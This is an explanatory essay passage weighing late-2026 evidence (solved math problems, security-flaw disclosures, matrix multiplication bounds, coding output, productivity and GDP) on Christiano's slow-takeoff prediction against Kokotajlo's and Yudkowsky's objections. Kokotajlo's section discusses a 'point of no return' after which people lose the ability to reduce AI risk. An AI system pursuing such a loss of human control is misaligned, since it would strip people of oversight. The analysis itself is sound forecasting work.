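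The number of solutions also depends on how many problems someone tries. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000, and it solved or made progress on 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, each success cost between about $1,000 and $11,000. An earlier OpenAI result had required a swarm of 10,000 AI agents. An expensive solution followed by cheaper ones fits Christiano's picture, although the swarm worked on a harder problem than most of the 372 problems, and the cheaper solutions came only about a month later.

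The usefulness of the solutions is less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways, some of practical value. The number of solved problems jumped, but most of the solutions' value, if it comes, will come later and probably more gradually.

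### Discovery in security, mathematics and algorithms

Before most of these results appeared, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a wider acceleration. It gathered public records of discoveries in three fields and checked for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. The table compares 2025 with the part of 2026 that METR had data for, scaled up to a full year.

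| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36, 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39, 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 2.5 times |

These are large changes of slope, but exactly how much AI contributed is uncertain. Most of the extra disclosures at cURL and OpenSSL credit AI or a company that works on AI security, while only 1.3% of Microsoft's do. Part of the rise may come from spending, since Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws.

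Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. Vulncheck, a company that tracks attacks, reported that the number of known flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the gap may narrow. For now, a count of flaws probably exaggerates how much more useful AI has become to attackers or defenders.

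METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated but could not measure this well. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and mathematicians solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. In the first seven months or so of 2026, people and AI systems solved two more and half of another. The list of problems posed by Paul Erdős is longer, but its baseline was unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some of the solutions were years old. The results since August have settled whether mathematics accelerated.

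#### Algorithms and a jump in matrix multiplication

METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. This puzzled METR, because AI systems had improved on the best known solutions to several optimisation problems. METR suggested that people might be spending less on AI for such work, the work might suit AI less well, the data might be poor, or laboratories might be keeping their discoveries secret.

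Secrecy is at least part of the reason public evidence may miss faster progress in AI research. Anthropic said that its redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The public record of algorithms could therefore look flat while private progress sped up.

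One of METR's seven records has since improved substantially. The number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n*^ω. Mathematicians lowered the best proven upper limit on ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only to 2.3713 by 2024. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a new limit of 9/4, or 2.25, among its October results.

That step would have taken 15 years at the average rate since 1969, and about 700 years at the rate since 2010. It is a jump by either measure, and researchers were directly trying to improve this quantity, so it counts against the claim that optimised metrics move smoothly. Christiano could answer, as he did for Go, that few people worked on the problem and nobody spent much money on it. The jump also had little immediate effect on usefulness, because the methods behind such records typically save time only on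 tables far larger than anyone uses.

### What programmers produce

Software is a better test than mathematics because many people pay for it. In 2021 Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and gradually improve, and that they would make programming much faster well before AI transformed the world. Programming has become much faster at Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI.

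An eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research output. METR's *Notes* (2026) summarises an argument by its researcher Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers there achieve. For example, if research output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double the output.

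The gap between activity and results also appears outside the laboratories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Releases may have grown less than coding because programmers spend much of their time on other work. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, each release would take 77% as long as before, and releases would rise by 30%. If coding became instant, releases would still rise by only 56%.

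If that is the reason, usefulness could later rise faster than coding ability. Once AI could also do most of the planning, testing and review, the remaining 64% of the work would shrink too, gradually if AI learned these tasks one at a time and suddenly if it learned them together. Low downloads suggest that demand is another limit, because people may not want much more of the kind of software that programmers now produce easily.

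These figures don't show whether output jumped, because they compare programmers with and without AI instead of tracking their output over time. They show that a measure of what the AI directly produces, such as lines of code, can rise several times as much as a measure of what reaches customers.

### Productivity and the world-output test

The effect is smaller still in national statistics. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, with no jump or visible change of slope. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI that runs there turns out to be useful.

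Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The test has no result as of late 2026, because output has not come close to doubling over either period. If output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it instead grew by 19% a year from the start of 2027, it would double by the end of 2030. If output doubled in a single year before any four-year doubling was complete, this would be a fast takeoff, even if AI had improved gradually.

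In a later reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano said the biggest question was probably how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars first, he thought a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one values speculative investment in AI. An industry with $100 billion in revenue that tripled every year would need just over four years to reach $10 trillion. So under this test, a short time to transformative AI makes a fast takeoff more likely, because weaker systems have less time to spread through the economy.

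Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. If competition cuts the price of a task to a tenth and people use AI for ten times as many tasks, revenue stays the same even though customers get much more from AI. Revenue can also jump when a company starts charging for something it used to give away.

### The dispute over GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, can respond late even to steady progress, as in the example where AI output triples every year. That example assumes that AI output adds to what people produce, but Christiano expects AI and people to be partly complementary, producing more together than the sum of what each could produce alone.

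Suppose a translator spends half the day drafting and half checking. An AI system that drafts instantly but can't check lets the translator finish twice as much work, even though the system can't do the whole job. This complementarity between AI and human work makes some of AI's benefits arrive earlier and more gradually. Christiano also expected shortages of computers and other capital, and the difficulty of continuing to raise investment so quickly, to slow takeoff. A commenter thought complementarity was too low to matter in practice.

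Christiano also saw reasons for a faster takeoff. Only a small share of people work on AI research, but AI companies might assign half of their AI systems to it. Progress could then speed up once AI matched the labour of millions of people, long before it matched that of billions and dominated world output. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of this was for scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to an extremely abrupt change. Two people with very similar expectations about the future could therefore get opposite answers from the test, depending on how they value AI research compared with other work.

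#### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor guide to what he thinks matters most, which is how soon people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He calls this the point of no return. Growth is a useful guide only if the AI abilities that speed it up are similar to those that lead to the point of no return, and take about as long to have their effect.

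Cost is one reason the point of no return and faster economic growth might come at different times. An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be well worth the price to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist. Governments might also keep their best systems for themselves. Kokotajlo cites the precedent of European powers, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, although world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. He cautions against relying heavily on such analogies, and claims only that the point of no return could come first.

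He would instead call takeoff slow to the extent that:

- smaller failures give warning of catastrophic ones;
- the leading AI systems differ from one another;
- many people are worried about the risks;
- progress is spread over many projects;
- the world has already become strange.

This definition is closer to what he cares about, but observers could easily disagree about whether the world had met it. His argument against using GDP to measure danger is convincing. It is a much weaker objection to Christiano's prediction about usefulness, because it mainly shows that a smooth rise in usefulness need not be reassuring.

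#### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky's argument about regulation and slow adoption bears more directly on usefulness. He expected them to keep output near its trend until a powerful enough AI got around them. In 2021 he argued that laws, institutions and habits limit world output more than technology does. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that approval took up most of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Building far more houses would also raise output, but the law often forbids it, and he expected the law to forbid AI systems from building them too.

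Christiano replied that he meant AI's effect on overall output after allowing for every realistic bottleneck. If a human gatekeeper always remained the main bottleneck, his prediction would be wrong. He also conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. His forecast therefore depends on both smooth technical progress and people adopting AI as it improves.

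The figures for 2026 fit Yudkowsky's expectation so far, but they are little evidence for it over Christiano's, because Christiano also expects AI to have little effect on world output while it accounts for only a small share of the total. Their predictions will differ clearly only when AI can do a large part of the world's work. If regulation and habit still keep output near its trend then, Yudkowsky will have been right about GDP, even if AI's potential usefulness grew smoothly throughout.

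### Whether the prediction can be tested

Existing measures of usefulness are good enough to test Christiano's prediction on particular tasks, but not yet for AI as a whole. Counts of solved problems and discovered software flaws respond quickly to improvements in AI, but they don't measure the value of each discovery. Output and revenue reflect some of that value, but they also depend on regulation, prices and investment. Total productivity can hide a jump in a field that makes up a small part of the economy, so the absence of a jump in the total is weak evidence that AI's usefulness has grown smoothly.

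In 2021 Christiano suggested holding resources fixed and tracking how the quality of the output changes in a given field. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress should be. For paid work, the axis could be money. Researchers could give each year's best systems the same budget and the same varied sample of jobs, then ask customers what they would pay for the results, without telling them who did the work. This would still leave out jobs that nobody had thought of when the sample was chosen, and a new ability may be worth most in those jobs.
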